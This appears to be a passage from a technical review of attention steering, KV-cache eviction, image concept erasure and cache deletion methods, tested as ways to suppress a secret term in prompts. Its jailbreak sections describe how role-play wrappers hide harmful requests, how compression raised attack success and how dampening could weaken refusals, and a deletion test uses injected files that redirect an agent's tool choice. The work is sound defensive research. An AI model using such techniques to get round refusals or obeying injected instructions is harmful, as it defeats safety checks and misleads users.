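If *g*⁻ is 0, the part of the key along the kept directions grows by a factor of 1 + *g*⁺/2 and the rest stays the same. SEKA edits only heads in which the keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant questions. In the Qwen3 models, these heads are mostly in the middle and late layers.

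A variant called AdaSEKA learns four sets of directions from four datasets. For each prompt, it gives more weight to the sets that align with the last token's query. This reduces the number of settings to tune from four to two.

Some directions may be strong in SEKA only because the keys share them whatever the question. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, remove these by analysing the difference between the two conditions:

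Ω = **H**ᵀ(**H**⁺ − **H**⁻) / *N*

The rows of **H** are the keys from *N* sentences presented alone, and **H**⁺ and **H**⁻ hold the keys after relevant and irrelevant questions, respectively. A direction that contributes equally in both conditions cancels out.

PRISM-Δ also replaces SEKA's cutoff for heads with a weight *w* = log(1 + exp(*D* − δ)), where *D* is the average distance between a head's keys in the two conditions and δ is a setting. Every head gets some weight, and heads that react more strongly to relevance get more. The new key is **k** + *g* · *w* · *P***k**. A second version, PRISM-ΔV, also applies this kind of edit to values.

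### Results

Both teams tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. In CounterFact, the prompt contains an old fact and then a new one that replaces it, for example that a basketball player now plays baseball. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. In the biographies task, the model has to give a person's occupation, and the sentence that states it is highlighted. In the pronouns task, the model has to rewrite a biography with "they", and that instruction is highlighted.

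| Method | CounterFact, Qwen3-4B | Biographies, Qwen3-4B | Pronouns, Qwen3-4B | Pronouns, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.0 | 79.8 | 93.1 | 41.3 |
| Asterisks around the text | 57.7 | 82.9 | 95.8 | 38.9 |
| PASTA | 97.2 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 67.4 |
| SEKA | 99.0 | 91.0 | 95.2 | 81.5 |
| AdaSEKA | 98.9 | 91.9 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
| PRISM-Δ | 99.1 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 89.1 |
| PRISM-ΔV | 98.1 | 92.4 | 96.1 | 90.2 |

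Steering helps most where the unsteered model does badly. On the pronoun benchmark, the best steering method more than doubles Gemma 3 4B's score, but for Qwen3-4B most methods do no better than adding a pair of asterisks to the prompt.

The differences between the newer methods are small. Ge and colleagues report that one of their two versions of PRISM-Δ matched or beat the best existing method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. They exclude AdaSEKA from that count because it needs much more memory. AdaSEKA beat SEKA and both versions of PRISM-Δ in 5 of the 15 combinations where they compared all four.

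Both teams also used prompts with 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models often miss an answer in the middle of such a prompt. When Li and colleagues highlighted the middle passages, SEKA raised accuracy there enough to make the middle the best position. Highlighting all the passages could slightly worsen the tendency to miss answers in the middle. Dampening a large part of a prompt should have a similar limit, because attention weights depend on how tokens compare with one another.

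### Keys and values

Ge and colleagues tested the edits to keys and values separately. The table shows accuracy on biographies, the score on pronouns, and fluency, which they measured as the variety of two- and three-word sequences in the output.

| What the software edits | Biographies, Qwen3-4B | Biographies, Qwen3-8B | Pronouns, Gemma 3 4B | Fluency on biographies, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
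| Nothing | 79.8 | 76.2 | 41.3 | 4.64 |
| Values | 82.4 | 79.2 | 52.4 | 4.67 |
| Keys | 92.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 4.13 |
| Keys and values | 92.4 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 4.12 |

Editing keys produced most of the gain and all of the loss in fluency. However, in the combined version for Qwen3-4B on biographies, the key setting was four times the value setting. In an average head, these settings lengthen the edited part of a key by about 29% and the edited part of a value by about 7%. A change to a key also passes through an exponential in the softmax, which can make its effect much larger.

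The advantage of editing keys over values probably doesn't carry over to dampening. Lengthening a token's value vector slightly has little effect when the token receives little attention. But setting the value to zero stops a head from passing on any of the token's content, while setting the key to zero doesn't.

Ge and colleagues recommend editing values as well as keys when text quality matters, but the evidence is mixed. Adding value edits slightly lowered fluency but raised coherence, as rated by a language model, from 3.78 to 4.05 out of 5. Unsteered answers scored 4.28. On CounterFact with Gemma 3 12B, adding value edits lowered the score from 98.9 to 93.4, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

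### Selected heads or all heads

Li and colleagues also replaced SEKA's learned directions with random ones. Qwen3-4B still scored 95.0 on CounterFact, compared with 99.0 with the learned directions and 45.0 without steering. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from lengthening the keys in suitable heads, whatever the direction.

The choice of heads mattered more for some models than for others. When the researchers used random directions in every head, Qwen3-4B's score on pronouns fell from 90.4 to 42.0, less than half its unsteered score. Qwen3-14B's fell only from 96.3 to 88.6, and its CounterFact score rose from 86.3 to 95.3. The researchers didn't report testing learned directions in every head.

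When Ge and colleagues gave every head the same weight using PRISM-Δ's directions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on biographies fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%. With SEKA's random directions, going from selected heads to all heads had lowered it from 86.6% to 71.8%. Editing many heads may therefore do little harm if the directions are well chosen. This is encouraging for dampening, which has to cover every head that could carry the secret. However, the edit tested here was a small increase in keys, which is much milder than a block.

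PASTA's results also depend heavily on the choice of heads. Its original search tests each head separately and takes about two hours. On Qwen3-4B, the heads it found gave a score of 97.2 on CounterFact but only 47.2 on pronouns, about half the unsteered score. A different set, based on SEKA's selection, gave 82.6 on CounterFact and 95.8 on pronouns. The first table shows PASTA's best result for each task.

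### Speed and memory

Li and colleagues timed their methods and PASTA on Qwen3-8B, using prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. Without steering, a prompt took 0.55 seconds. Ge and colleagues timed PRISM-Δ on the same model but different hardware, and their unsteered time was 1.18 seconds. The table therefore gives each method's extra time as a percentage of the unsteered time in the same test.

| Method | Extra time | Extra peak memory |
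|---|---|---|
| PASTA | 187% | 23.12 GB |
| SEKA | 5% | 0.03 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 49% | 15.59 GB |
| PRISM-Δ | 26% | 0.02 GB |
| PRISM-ΔV | 27% | 0.04 GB |

The unsteered model uses 27.63 GB of memory, and PASTA nearly doubles that. SEKA's overhead is small even though it edited 175 of the model's 288 sets of stored keys.

Once a detector has flagged the tokens, dampening should add no more overhead than SEKA, since multiplying a key or value by a constant takes less computation than a projection. The main overhead would come from the detector and, if the operator wants to block the flagged tokens starting at the first layer, the second pass over the prompt.

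An operator who uses fast attention kernels also has fewer edits to choose from. Scaling keys or values works with FlashAttention because it happens before the kernel runs, but changing individual attention weights requires the full attention matrix. Subtracting a fixed amount from a token's logit is more predictable than scaling its key, but Ge and colleagues list Spotlight, a 2026 method that adds a bias to the logits, as incompatible with FlashAttention. Scaling the value is a good alternative, although it affects every head that shares that value.

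### Do the results carry over to dampening?

Raising attention to one part of a prompt lowers the share that goes to the rest. When PASTA or SEKA highlights the new fact in CounterFact, the sentence with the old fact loses attention in the steered heads. The jump from 45% to 99% is therefore some evidence that lowering attention to a statement can stop it from determining the answer.

But CounterFact's test for this is easy to pass. If the model gives "baseball" a probability of 51% and "basketball" 49%, the test counts that as a full success. A model could score 100% even if the old answer were the second most likely in every case, which would be a serious leak if that answer were a secret.

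Highlighting can also work when only a small number of heads are edited. SEKA evened out Qwen3-8B's accuracy across the 30 passages by editing between 41 and 48 of its 288 sets of keys. The other heads could attend to the passages as before, because strengthening the signal in some heads was enough. In dampening, the model could still pick up the name through those unedited heads.

Errors in choosing tokens also do more harm in dampening than in highlighting. Ge and colleagues tested PRISM-Δ on biographies, using retrieval software to choose which text to highlight. The best selector found 76% of the right tokens, and Qwen3-4B still achieved 88% of the gain from perfect highlighting. When they replaced 20% of the highlighted tokens with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Highlighting can miss a quarter of a sentence because the remaining words usually convey its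 meaning, but the text that dampening misses may contain the forbidden term itself, such as "Larkspur".

Reversing the sign of a key edit may not reverse its effect either. For Gemma 3 12B on pronouns, Li and colleagues' best SEKA setting was negative. It shrank the edited part of each highlighted key by a quarter, yet the model's score for following the highlighted instruction rose from 93.9 to 97.7. Ge and colleagues also ended up with a negative setting for this model and task. Neither team was testing dampening or reported what happened to attention in this case. The score may have risen because many of the logits were negative, so shrinking the keys raised them.

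Of these researchers, only Deiseroth and colleagues tested dampening directly. They rank tokens by their effect and give an example in which suppressing "soccer" or "math" in a prompt moves the model's continuation away from that subject. Masking tokens completely gave worse explanations than partially suppressing them. This doesn't show that partial suppression is better at hiding a secret, because an explanation only has to identify which tokens matter.

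### When attention moves to the wrong tokens

Steering often makes a model worse at unrelated tasks. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace much of this damage to attention that moves away from tokens the model needs. They study a method that adds a fixed vector **r** to a head's queries, for example to make the model more truthful. With strength λ, the logit of each token *j* changes by

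λ (**r** · **k**ⱼ) / √*d*

where **k**ⱼ is the token's key and *d* is the number of entries in it. Because keys differ, the added vector pulls attention towards some tokens and away from others, whether or not they have anything to do with truthfulness.

The researchers define a head's focus set as the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of its attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, the focus set contained fewer than 30 tokens. Steering often moved attention from the focus set to the other tokens, and stronger steering moved more. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. In one case, the steered model generated a false claim that a problem didn't include the cost of a pizza.

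Removing every direction along which the keys differ would prevent this but would also stop the steering. Even removing directions that accounted for 20% of the variation between keys eliminated most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues therefore developed SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), which removes only the main directions that separate focus tokens from the rest. It does this in the 20% of heads where steering is most likely to move attention between the two groups.

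With SKOP, accuracy on the maths problems recovered to 66.6%, and the truthfulness score was almost the same as with ordinary steering (65.9 compared with 66.1, up from 46.1 without steering). In a separate test, the researchers steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked for facts in texts of 16,000 tokens. It found 97.8% of the facts without steering, 72.6% with ordinary steering and 88.2% with SKOP. This test covers only one model and one formatting instruction.

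Dampening doesn't directly cause the same problem. Masking a flagged token raises the weights of all the other tokens by the same factor, so the balance between the other focus tokens and the rest doesn't change. But the head's output changes, and later layers compute their queries and keys partly from that output, so their attention could still move to the wrong tokens.

False flags are a more direct risk. If the detector wrongly flags the price of the pizza, dampening hides a number that the model needs, and the result could be the same as in the steered model. Since so few tokens receive most of the attention, one false flag on a focus token may do more harm than dozens elsewhere. An operator could measure this on harmless prompts by counting the wrongly flagged tokens and adding up the attention they receive. Maths problems and searches for facts in long texts would be good tests of the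 damage, because both depend on a few specific tokens.

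## Safety trials in chat models and image generators

Many safety trials are a harder test than steering benchmarks because they use prompts that people or programs have written to get harmful output, rather than prompts from ordinary users. In chat models, the tested methods closest to dampening discard cache entries. In image generators, researchers edit the text vectors that the image attends to, or the values computed from them.

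### Discarding a harmful request from the cache

A jailbreak prompt usually wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play story, that keeps the model from refusing. RobustKV (Jiang et al., 2024) defends against this by discarding part of the prompt's KV cache. According to *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026), RobustKV ranks the prompt's tokens by the attention they receive and discards the lowest-ranked share, typically 20%, at every attention head.

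Jiang and colleagues observed that a jailbreak works only if its wrapper draws more attention than the harmful request. The words of the request therefore tend to be among the tokens with the least attention, which the eviction removes. An attacker can rewrite the prompt so that the request draws more attention and survives, but then the model is more likely to refuse it. Jiang and colleagues call this the "evasiveness dilemma".

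The ranking measures importance, not harm. RobustKV would evict the same share of a harmless prompt, and it would probably keep the name in the Larkspur memo, because a question about the name draws attention to it. Ni and Lao accept that RobustKV is an effective defence but point out that harmful words aren't guaranteed to get little attention. A role-play wrapper could raise attention to the request without triggering a refusal.

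Discarding tokens with low attention isn't enough by itself to stop attacks. Jiang and colleagues found that SnapKV, which discards such tokens to compress the cache and save memory, barely changed the success rates of two standard attacks. One possible reason is that SnapKV chooses tokens separately in each attention head, so it can discard a harmful word's entry in one head and keep it in another.

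### When suppression weakens refusals

Compression can make jailbreaks more successful. Ni and Lao tested FastKV, which lets every token take part in attention up to a chosen layer and then passes on only the tokens with the highest attention scores. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdvPrompter, a method that trains a language model to write jailbreaks, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. When FastKV kept 25% of the tokens, the success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for attacks written with the same Llama model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for attacks written with a Mistral model.

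Ni and Lao propose that the wrapper draws attention away from the harmful words, so FastKV drops them and the later layers have too little evidence to trigger a refusal. RobustKV works by dropping the same words, but the two findings may be compatible because FastKV drops tokens partway through the network, after later tokens have already attended to them. Those later tokens may hold enough information for the model to answer the request, but too little for it to recognise the request as harmful.

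*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) examines harmless prompts that models refuse because of particular words. The researchers identified these words and tried several remedies on four Llama models, including rephrasing the prompt and lowering attention to the words. Both often made the models much more willing to answer harmless prompts, but lowering attention also caused the largest increase in answers to unsafe prompts. The effect was only moderate in Llama-3.1-8B, the newest of the four. The attention remedy also mildly suppressed output scores, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from lowering attention alone.

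A chat model needs to read harmful words in order to refuse a request, so partially dampening those words could work as a jailbreak. The Larkspur example doesn't have this problem because the company wants the model to answer without the name. An operator could test for the jailbreak risk by trying several dampening factors on harmful prompts and checking whether refusals fall before the harmful content disappears.

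### Adding a harm score to cache compression

Ni and Lao's own system, AnchorKV, adds a concept score to FastKV:

1. At the layer where FastKV drops tokens, the researchers take the difference of means between the keys of harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a harm direction in each head.
2. When a user sends a prompt, the software projects each token's key onto these directions and averages the results over the heads.
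3. It turns this harm score into a penalty and subtracts the penalty from the token's attention score. A setting λ controls the strength, and at λ = 0 the system behaves exactly like FastKV.
4. The tokens with the highest remaining scores continue to the later layers.

AnchorKV's detector is closer than *ICON*'s to the one in the Larkspur example because it scores each token's content. But it computes the score from keys instead of the residual stream, and AnchorKV drops tokens instead of weakening them.

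Harmful and harmless prompts both had average scores below zero, so the sign of the score couldn't separate them. Ni and Lao instead set the threshold halfway between the two groups' median scores on a separate set of prompts.

The harm direction distinguished new harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.996. That figure is for whole prompts, and the DSAS results showed that a probe can do much worse on single tokens. The harmful prompts also came from a public benchmark, while the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the harmless ones, so some of the separation could come from differences in writing style rather than harm.

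Ni and Lao report a substantial improvement in safety with a small loss of usefulness. But when they set the penalty too high, it removed too much of the prompt's main content and the model became less safe again.

### Counting refusals correctly

A safety trial also needs a reliable way to recognise a refusal. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each after safety instructions and 2,048 tokens of neutral filler. They compared the full cache with one that kept only the first four tokens and the last 30%. Because the request came at the end, this eviction mainly removed the text before it.

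| Measure | Full cache | Reduced cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to a keyword filter | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals according to a trained classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals according to a small language model | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Correct answers to maths and logic questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The keyword filter looks for phrases typical of refusals, but after the eviction the model often refused in different words. A person checked the 56 replies on which the filter and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of replies the filter counted as refusals fell from 96% to 39%, while the classifier counted every reply as a refusal. A dampening trial that relied on keywords could therefore report a safety failure that didn't happen.

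But on a second set of 200 prompts, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, the classifier's count fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, so this eviction may have caused some real failures. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gupta that found a "safety tax" from eviction and reduced it by protecting the tokens of the safety policy. A dampening method could similarly exempt the system's own instructions from the detector.

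### How an image reads its prompt

Most of the image trials use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into an image over a series of denoising steps. A text encoder, CLIP, first converts the prompt into 77 vectors called text embeddings. The model's cross-attention layers compute a query from each image patch and a key and a value from each text embedding, so a patch where a face is forming can draw information from the word "glasses".

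The encoder places a start marker before the prompt and fills the unused positions after it with end-of-text markers. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) found that these end-of-text markers repeat the prompt's content. When they asked for "a man without glasses", the model usually drew glasses anyway. They then set some of the text embeddings to zero before passing them to the image model.

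| Embeddings set to zero | Glasses in the image |
|---|---|
| "glasses" | Yes |
| All end-of-text markers | Yes |
| "glasses" and all end-of-text markers | No |

CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, so every end-of-text marker can attend to the whole prompt. If each word is one token, this prompt leaves 72 markers, all of them relay positions. Setting "glasses" to zero removes the word only after the markers have copied its content.

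The copies are highly redundant. In a prompt about a bearded man with glasses, a beanie and a blue shirt, Li and colleagues replaced every word's embedding with that of a single marker, and the image still had similar content. They also rebuilt the markers' embeddings from an average of only about eight independent directions, and the images were almost identical to the originals.

### Cleaning the end-of-text markers

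Zeroing every marker removes the glasses but often changes the rest of the image. Li and colleagues therefore remove the unwanted content more selectively, in two stages.

First, they put the embeddings of the unwanted word and all the markers into one matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into directions, each with a strength σ. They assume that the strongest directions represent the unwanted object and replace each strength with σ · e^(−σ). A strength of 5 shrinks to 0.03, while a strength of 0.1 only falls to 0.09. They checked the assumption and found that removing only the two strongest directions made the glasses disappear, while removing only the 70 weakest did not.

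The markers also repeat the wanted words, so the strongest directions probably include some of "man". The second stage corrects for this by adjusting the text embeddings during the first 20 denoising steps, to keep attention to the wanted words close to its original pattern and move attention to the unwanted word away from its original pattern.

The next table shows the average score that an object detector gave the unwanted object, where lower is better. The first column covers random objects in about 100 captions, and the second covers cars.

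| Method | Random objects | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.451 | 0.664 |
| Lower attention to the named word | 0.339 | 0.634 |
| Negative prompt that names the object | 0.141 | 0.513 |
| First stage only | 0.367 | Not reported |
| Both stages | 0.132 | 0.042 |

Lowering attention to the word itself with an earlier method, Prompt-to-Prompt, is the closest of these to dampening. It reduced the score for cars by less than 5%, as we would expect if the markers still supplied the car. The first stage alone also achieved little. Most of the gain came from the second stage, which brings the total time to about half a minute per image.

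This trial gives less evidence about damage because one of its main measures improves with any change to the set of images, whether the change removes the object or spoils the background. Negative prompts scored well on it partly because they altered the structure and style of the whole image.

### Finding unsafe words and projecting them away

Li and colleagues' method needs a user to point out the unwanted word. SAFREE, by Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, finds such words automatically:

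1. The operator lists phrases for the forbidden concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". Their embeddings span an unsafe subspace.
2. The software leaves out one prompt token at a time, averages the remaining embeddings, and measures how far the average lies from the subspace.
3. If leaving out a token puts the average more than 1% further away than is typical for the other tokens, the software flags that token.
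4. It removes the part of the flagged token's embedding that lies in the unsafe subspace, then projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own averages.

The threshold is relative to the rest of the prompt, so the software might not flag any tokens if every word were equally unsafe. It may also flag a word in a harmless prompt if that word stands out by 1%. SAFREE limits the damage from such errors by using the edited embeddings in only some of the denoising steps. The published formula gives between 5 and 9 steps, with more when the projection changes the prompt more. Another component weakens some coarse features of the developing image.

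Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE with five sets of prompts that can produce nudity. The table shows the percentage of prompts that did so. SLD steers the image away from unsafe text at each step, RECE edits the model's weights with a formula, and MACE retrains the model. The last row gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much each method's images for ordinary captions differ from the unmodified model's.

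| Prompt set | No defence | SLD (strongest setting) | RECE | MACE | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 11.5 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1 | 57.0 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 47.9 | 65.5 | 17.6 | 28.2 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 74.2 | 38.1 | 14.6 | 38.4 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 18.3 | 58.5 |
| Change to ordinary images (FID) | – | 50.5 | 37.6 | 52.2 | 36.4 |

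SAFREE did better than SLD on every prompt set and changed ordinary images less. MACE blocked more attacks than SAFREE but changed ordinary images more. SAFREE reduced attack success by about 80% on I2P, a set of ordinary unsafe prompts, but more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which are designed to defeat defences, still got through.

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the flagged embeddings with empty ones, which removes those words completely. The attack success rate was then 43.0% on P4D and 51.2% on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 41.7% and 59.7% for projection alone. The attacks that still succeeded must have worked through embeddings that SAFREE didn't flag, so suppressing the flagged tokens more strongly wouldn't have stopped them.

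The method also helped in newer models. The success rate of the P4D attack fell from 70.9% to 28.5% in SDXL and from 71.5% to 27.1% in Stable Diffusion 3. In the video generator CogVideoX-5B, the rate of unsafe output fell from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts, but only from 80% to 59% for violent ones.

### Removing a concept from the values

SAFREE edits the embeddings from which the image model computes both keys and values. AdaVD, which Wang, Li and colleagues describe in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), edits only the values. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that keys mostly control where things appear in an image and values control what they look like.

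To erase "Van Gogh", the software takes the embedding of the last token, "gogh", which has read the whole name, and computes its value **t** in each cross-attention layer. It then replaces the value **v** at every position in the prompt, except the start marker, with

**v** − δ · (**t** · **v** / **t** · **t**) · **t**

If δ is 1, this removes the entire component of **v** along **t** and leaves the rest. The edit can also cover the end-of-text markers and remove copies of the concept there.

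Wang and colleagues found that applying the full projection everywhere removed too much, so they let δ depend on the cosine similarity of **v** and **t**:

δ = 2 / (1 + exp(−100 · (cos(**t**, **v**) − 0.93)))

This works almost like a threshold at a similarity of 0.93, where δ is 1. At 0.90, δ is only 0.09, and at 0.97 it is 1.96, which almost reverses the part along **t**. Mickey has a similarity of 0.65 to Snoopy, so erasing Snoopy leaves Mickey almost unchanged. Of the image systems described here, AdaVD comes closest to dampening values at flagged tokens, but it weakens only the forbidden direction.

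Wang and colleagues compared AdaVD with other methods on prompts for paintings. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well an image matches a prompt that names Van Gogh. Lower is better because the methods are meant to remove his style. The other columns give the FID for two artists whose styles should stay the same. SPM trains a small add-on for each concept.

| Method for erasing Van Gogh | CLIP score for Van Gogh | Change to Picasso | Change to Monet |
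|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 29.2 | – | – |
| AdaVD | 24.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| SPM | 24.8 | 62.3 | 32.3 |
| Negative prompt | 24.9 | 141.6 | 124.5 |
| SAFREE | 25.8 | 130.4 | 128.7 |
| SLD | 27.5 | 104.0 | 109.1 |

AdaVD removed about as much of the style as the best alternative and did far less damage. However, it didn't always remove more than other methods. When the researchers erased Monet's style, negative prompts lowered the CLIP score to 24.5, compared with 26.3 for AdaVD.

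SAFREE's high figures reflect large changes to the other artists' images, but these usually kept the right style. In Yoon and colleagues' own test, GPT-4o recognised the other artists in 85% of images after SAFREE had erased Van Gogh, down from 95%.

AdaVD failed on a prompt that described *The Starry Night* as a masterpiece in Van Gogh's style. Wang and colleagues think several tokens, including "Starry Night", were so closely tied to the painter that the edit was too weak to remove him from all of them. Doubling the edit's strength or adding "Starry Night" to the list of targets fixed this case. The indirect name "the flower project" would pose the same problem in the Larkspur memo.

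### Choosing regions of the image instead of words

*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the fourth image system, uses attention to choose what to edit but doesn't change the attention itself. It works with Infinity-2B, which predicts a very coarse image and then increasingly fine ones. At the coarse scales, one image token can cover both a naked body and the beach behind it, so the edit has to be precise.

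The software compares each image token's query with keys for the unsafe concept and for unrelated ones such as "sky" and "beach". A softmax turns the resulting scores into a share for each concept, and the software flags tokens whose share for the unsafe concept exceeds a threshold. It uses only a few early blocks of the network because attention in later blocks was too diffuse to locate the concept. The threshold had to change with the concept, from 0.332 for nudity to 0.187 for SpongeBob.

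The model normally computes its output scores with and without the prompt and extrapolates from the difference. At flagged tokens, ScaleErasure replaces this calculation with

score without a prompt + 3 · (score for a safe concept − score for the unsafe concept)

It does so only at the third through eighth scales, and only in the parts of each token's output that closely match the output for the unsafe concept. The two extra passes through the model add 9% to the running time.

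On 931 sexual prompts from I2P, ScaleErasure reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 1,042 to 182. The best alternative, a version of the retraining method ESD, left 296, and the stronger of two SLD settings left 474. ScaleErasure also had the lowest FID on ordinary captions, at 2.9 compared with 6.4 for that version of ESD. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the alternatives to Infinity-2B themselves, so those methods may not have performed at their best.

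One test compared editing only the flagged image tokens with editing all of them. Editing all of them reduced the share of images that still showed nudity from 10.0% to 3.7%, but it did much more damage to the images, raising the FID from 2.9 to 73.1 (lower is better).

AdaVD and ScaleErasure removed similar shares of nudity on I2P, about 85% and 83%, but the figures come from different models, and ScaleErasure's detector used a stricter threshold for counting body parts. I2P isn't designed to defeat a particular defence, so these results don't show how either system would handle the attacks that got through SAFREE.

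### What carries over to chat models

The end-of-text result is the most useful for language models because it depends on the causal mask, which they also use. Chat software also adds special tokens after each request to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) proposes that these tokens, like the last token of the request, contain information about the whole request. If so, blocking only the harmful words after the model has read the prompt could leave information about them in the special tokens, just as zeroing "glasses" left information about glasses in the end-of-text markers.

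The remedy may not work in chat models, because they also use their special tokens to refuse. When the researchers left these tokens out of the prompt, every model they tested refused fewer harmful requests. Suppressing the harmful words and the special tokens together, as Li and colleagues did with glasses, might therefore remove the refusal as well as the request. An image generator doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to recognise nudity and decline to draw it. An image without the nudity counts as a success.

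The timing differs too. CLIP encodes the prompt once, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 every cross-attention layer computes its keys and values from the same 77 embeddings at every step. Editing those embeddings before the first step therefore affects all the prompt information that reaches the image. A language model recomputes each token's state at every layer, so an edit at a late layer can't remove information that attention has already passed to other tokens.

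A chat model also adds each token of its replies and the user's new messages to the cache, and any of these tokens can carry the concept forward. The number of positions that might need dampening therefore grows throughout the conversation, while Stable Diffusion's prompt never has more than 77 tokens.

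## Deletion experiments: what later tokens keep after a span is removed

An operator may learn that a word is forbidden only after the model has processed the text that follows it. Deletion experiments measure how much of the word's influence remains after it is removed at that point. Researchers let a model process a prompt, remove a passage from the KV cache, and compare the model's answers with its answers to the same prompt written without the passage.

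In KVEraser, the most detailed of these studies, Li and colleagues divide the text into a prefix, a span to remove and a suffix. Suppose the company stores its memo in the cache and users ask questions later. The prefix is then "Our secret project has the name", the span is "Larkspur", and the suffix is everything about the canteen and parking.

### Recomputation as the standard of comparison

Recomputation keeps the cache entries for the tokens before the span, deletes the span and processes the tokens after it again. Nothing in the new cache depends on the span, so the model's answers show how it responds when removal is perfect.

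Completely blocking attention to the span while the model reads the text closes every path from the span, so it should give nearly the same answers as recomputation. The recomputation scores are therefore a reasonable guide to the best that dampening could achieve if it completely blocked the right tokens from the first layer.

To recompute a suffix of *s* tokens after a prefix of *p* tokens, each head compares about *s* · *p* + *s*²/2 pairs of tokens. For a short span in the middle of a 32,000-token prompt, each head compares about 384 million pairs, or 75% of the 512 million needed to process the whole prompt. For a span near the start, as in the Larkspur memo, the share is close to 100%.

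In Li and colleagues' timings with Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing the suffix and answering took 21 seconds in total for a set of 1,000-token prompts and 664 seconds for a set of 32,000-token prompts.

### The three tests

The needle test hides two sentences in a collection of essays, each giving a different "special magic number" for the same random key. After the model has read everything, the software deletes the first sentence and prompts the model for the key's number. An answer counts only if it is the second number and nothing else. Since the keys and numbers are random, the model can't know them from training. Li and colleagues used 100 prompts at each of six lengths, from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

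For the question-answering test, they started with questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly from a long document. They inserted a misleading 100-token passage from Wikipedia and kept only cases where the new answer shared no words with the correct one. This left 822 questions from three datasets.

The tool-selection test imitates an attack on an agent. The researchers inserted a file with instructions to use the wrong tool, supported, for example, by a false claim that the right one had moved. They kept 100 cases in which Qwen3-8B chose the right tool without the file and the attacker's tool with it.

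They compared KVEraser and full recomputation with four methods that use less compute. Delete-and-shift, the closest to removal after reading, discards the span's entries and rotates the suffix's keys to their new positions. A second method leaves the cache unchanged and tells the model to ignore the span. The other two each recompute 15% of the suffix, one right after the span and the other just before the question.

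### What deletion leaves behind

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores are the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. The last column gives the total time for the 32,000-token needle prompts.

| Method | Needle, 1,000 tokens | Needle, 32,000 tokens | Question answering (three datasets) | Seconds at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 664 |
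| Delete-and-shift | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.63–0.79 | 80 |
| Instruction to ignore the span | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.33–0.64 | 33 |
| Recompute 15% after the span | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.79–0.91 | 153 |
| Recompute 15% before the question | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.63–0.79 | 221 |
| KVEraser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90–0.94 | 32 |

Deletion almost always failed the needle test, but the failure rate overstates how often the model revealed the deleted number. When Li and colleagues inspected the failures by hand, they found that the model often gave the right number along with others that matched neither sentence. The number from the span appeared mainly when they had instead left the span in the cache and told the model to ignore it.

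These errors show that the remaining cache was damaged, but not that the number had leaked. Perhaps the second sentence's entries still recorded that the key had two numbers, without recording what the first one was, so the model made one up. In the Larkspur case, this would be a partial leak, because the model might invent a name and a user could infer that the company had removed the real one.

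Recomputation scores 1.00 on question answering by design, because the researchers kept only questions that Llama answered correctly without the passage. They chose passages that had misled Qwen3-8B, so some may never have misled Llama. Without Llama's score before deletion, we can't tell how many of its correct answers are due to the deletion.

The results for Qwen3-8B are clearer, because every passage had changed its answer. Deletion restored the right answer for about 60% of the questions. In 168 cases (20%), the model's answer still came from the deleted passage. The remaining errors were incomplete answers or had no clear link to the passage.

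Tool selection gives the strongest evidence that specific content survived, because the deleted file named one particular wrong tool. The next table counts Qwen3-8B's choices in the 100 cases.

| Method | Right tool | Tool named in the deleted file | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-shift | 28 | 53 | 19 |
| Instruction to ignore the file | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Recompute 15% after the span | 42 | 44 | 14 |
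| Recompute 15% before the question | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| KVEraser | 86 | 14 | 0 |

After deletion, 73.6% of the failures still chose the attacker's tool. The model could no longer read the file, so the file's influence must have come through the suffix. But the file had succeeded in all 100 cases before deletion, so the 53% survival rate applies only to instructions that had already worked, and the rate for all malicious files would be lower.

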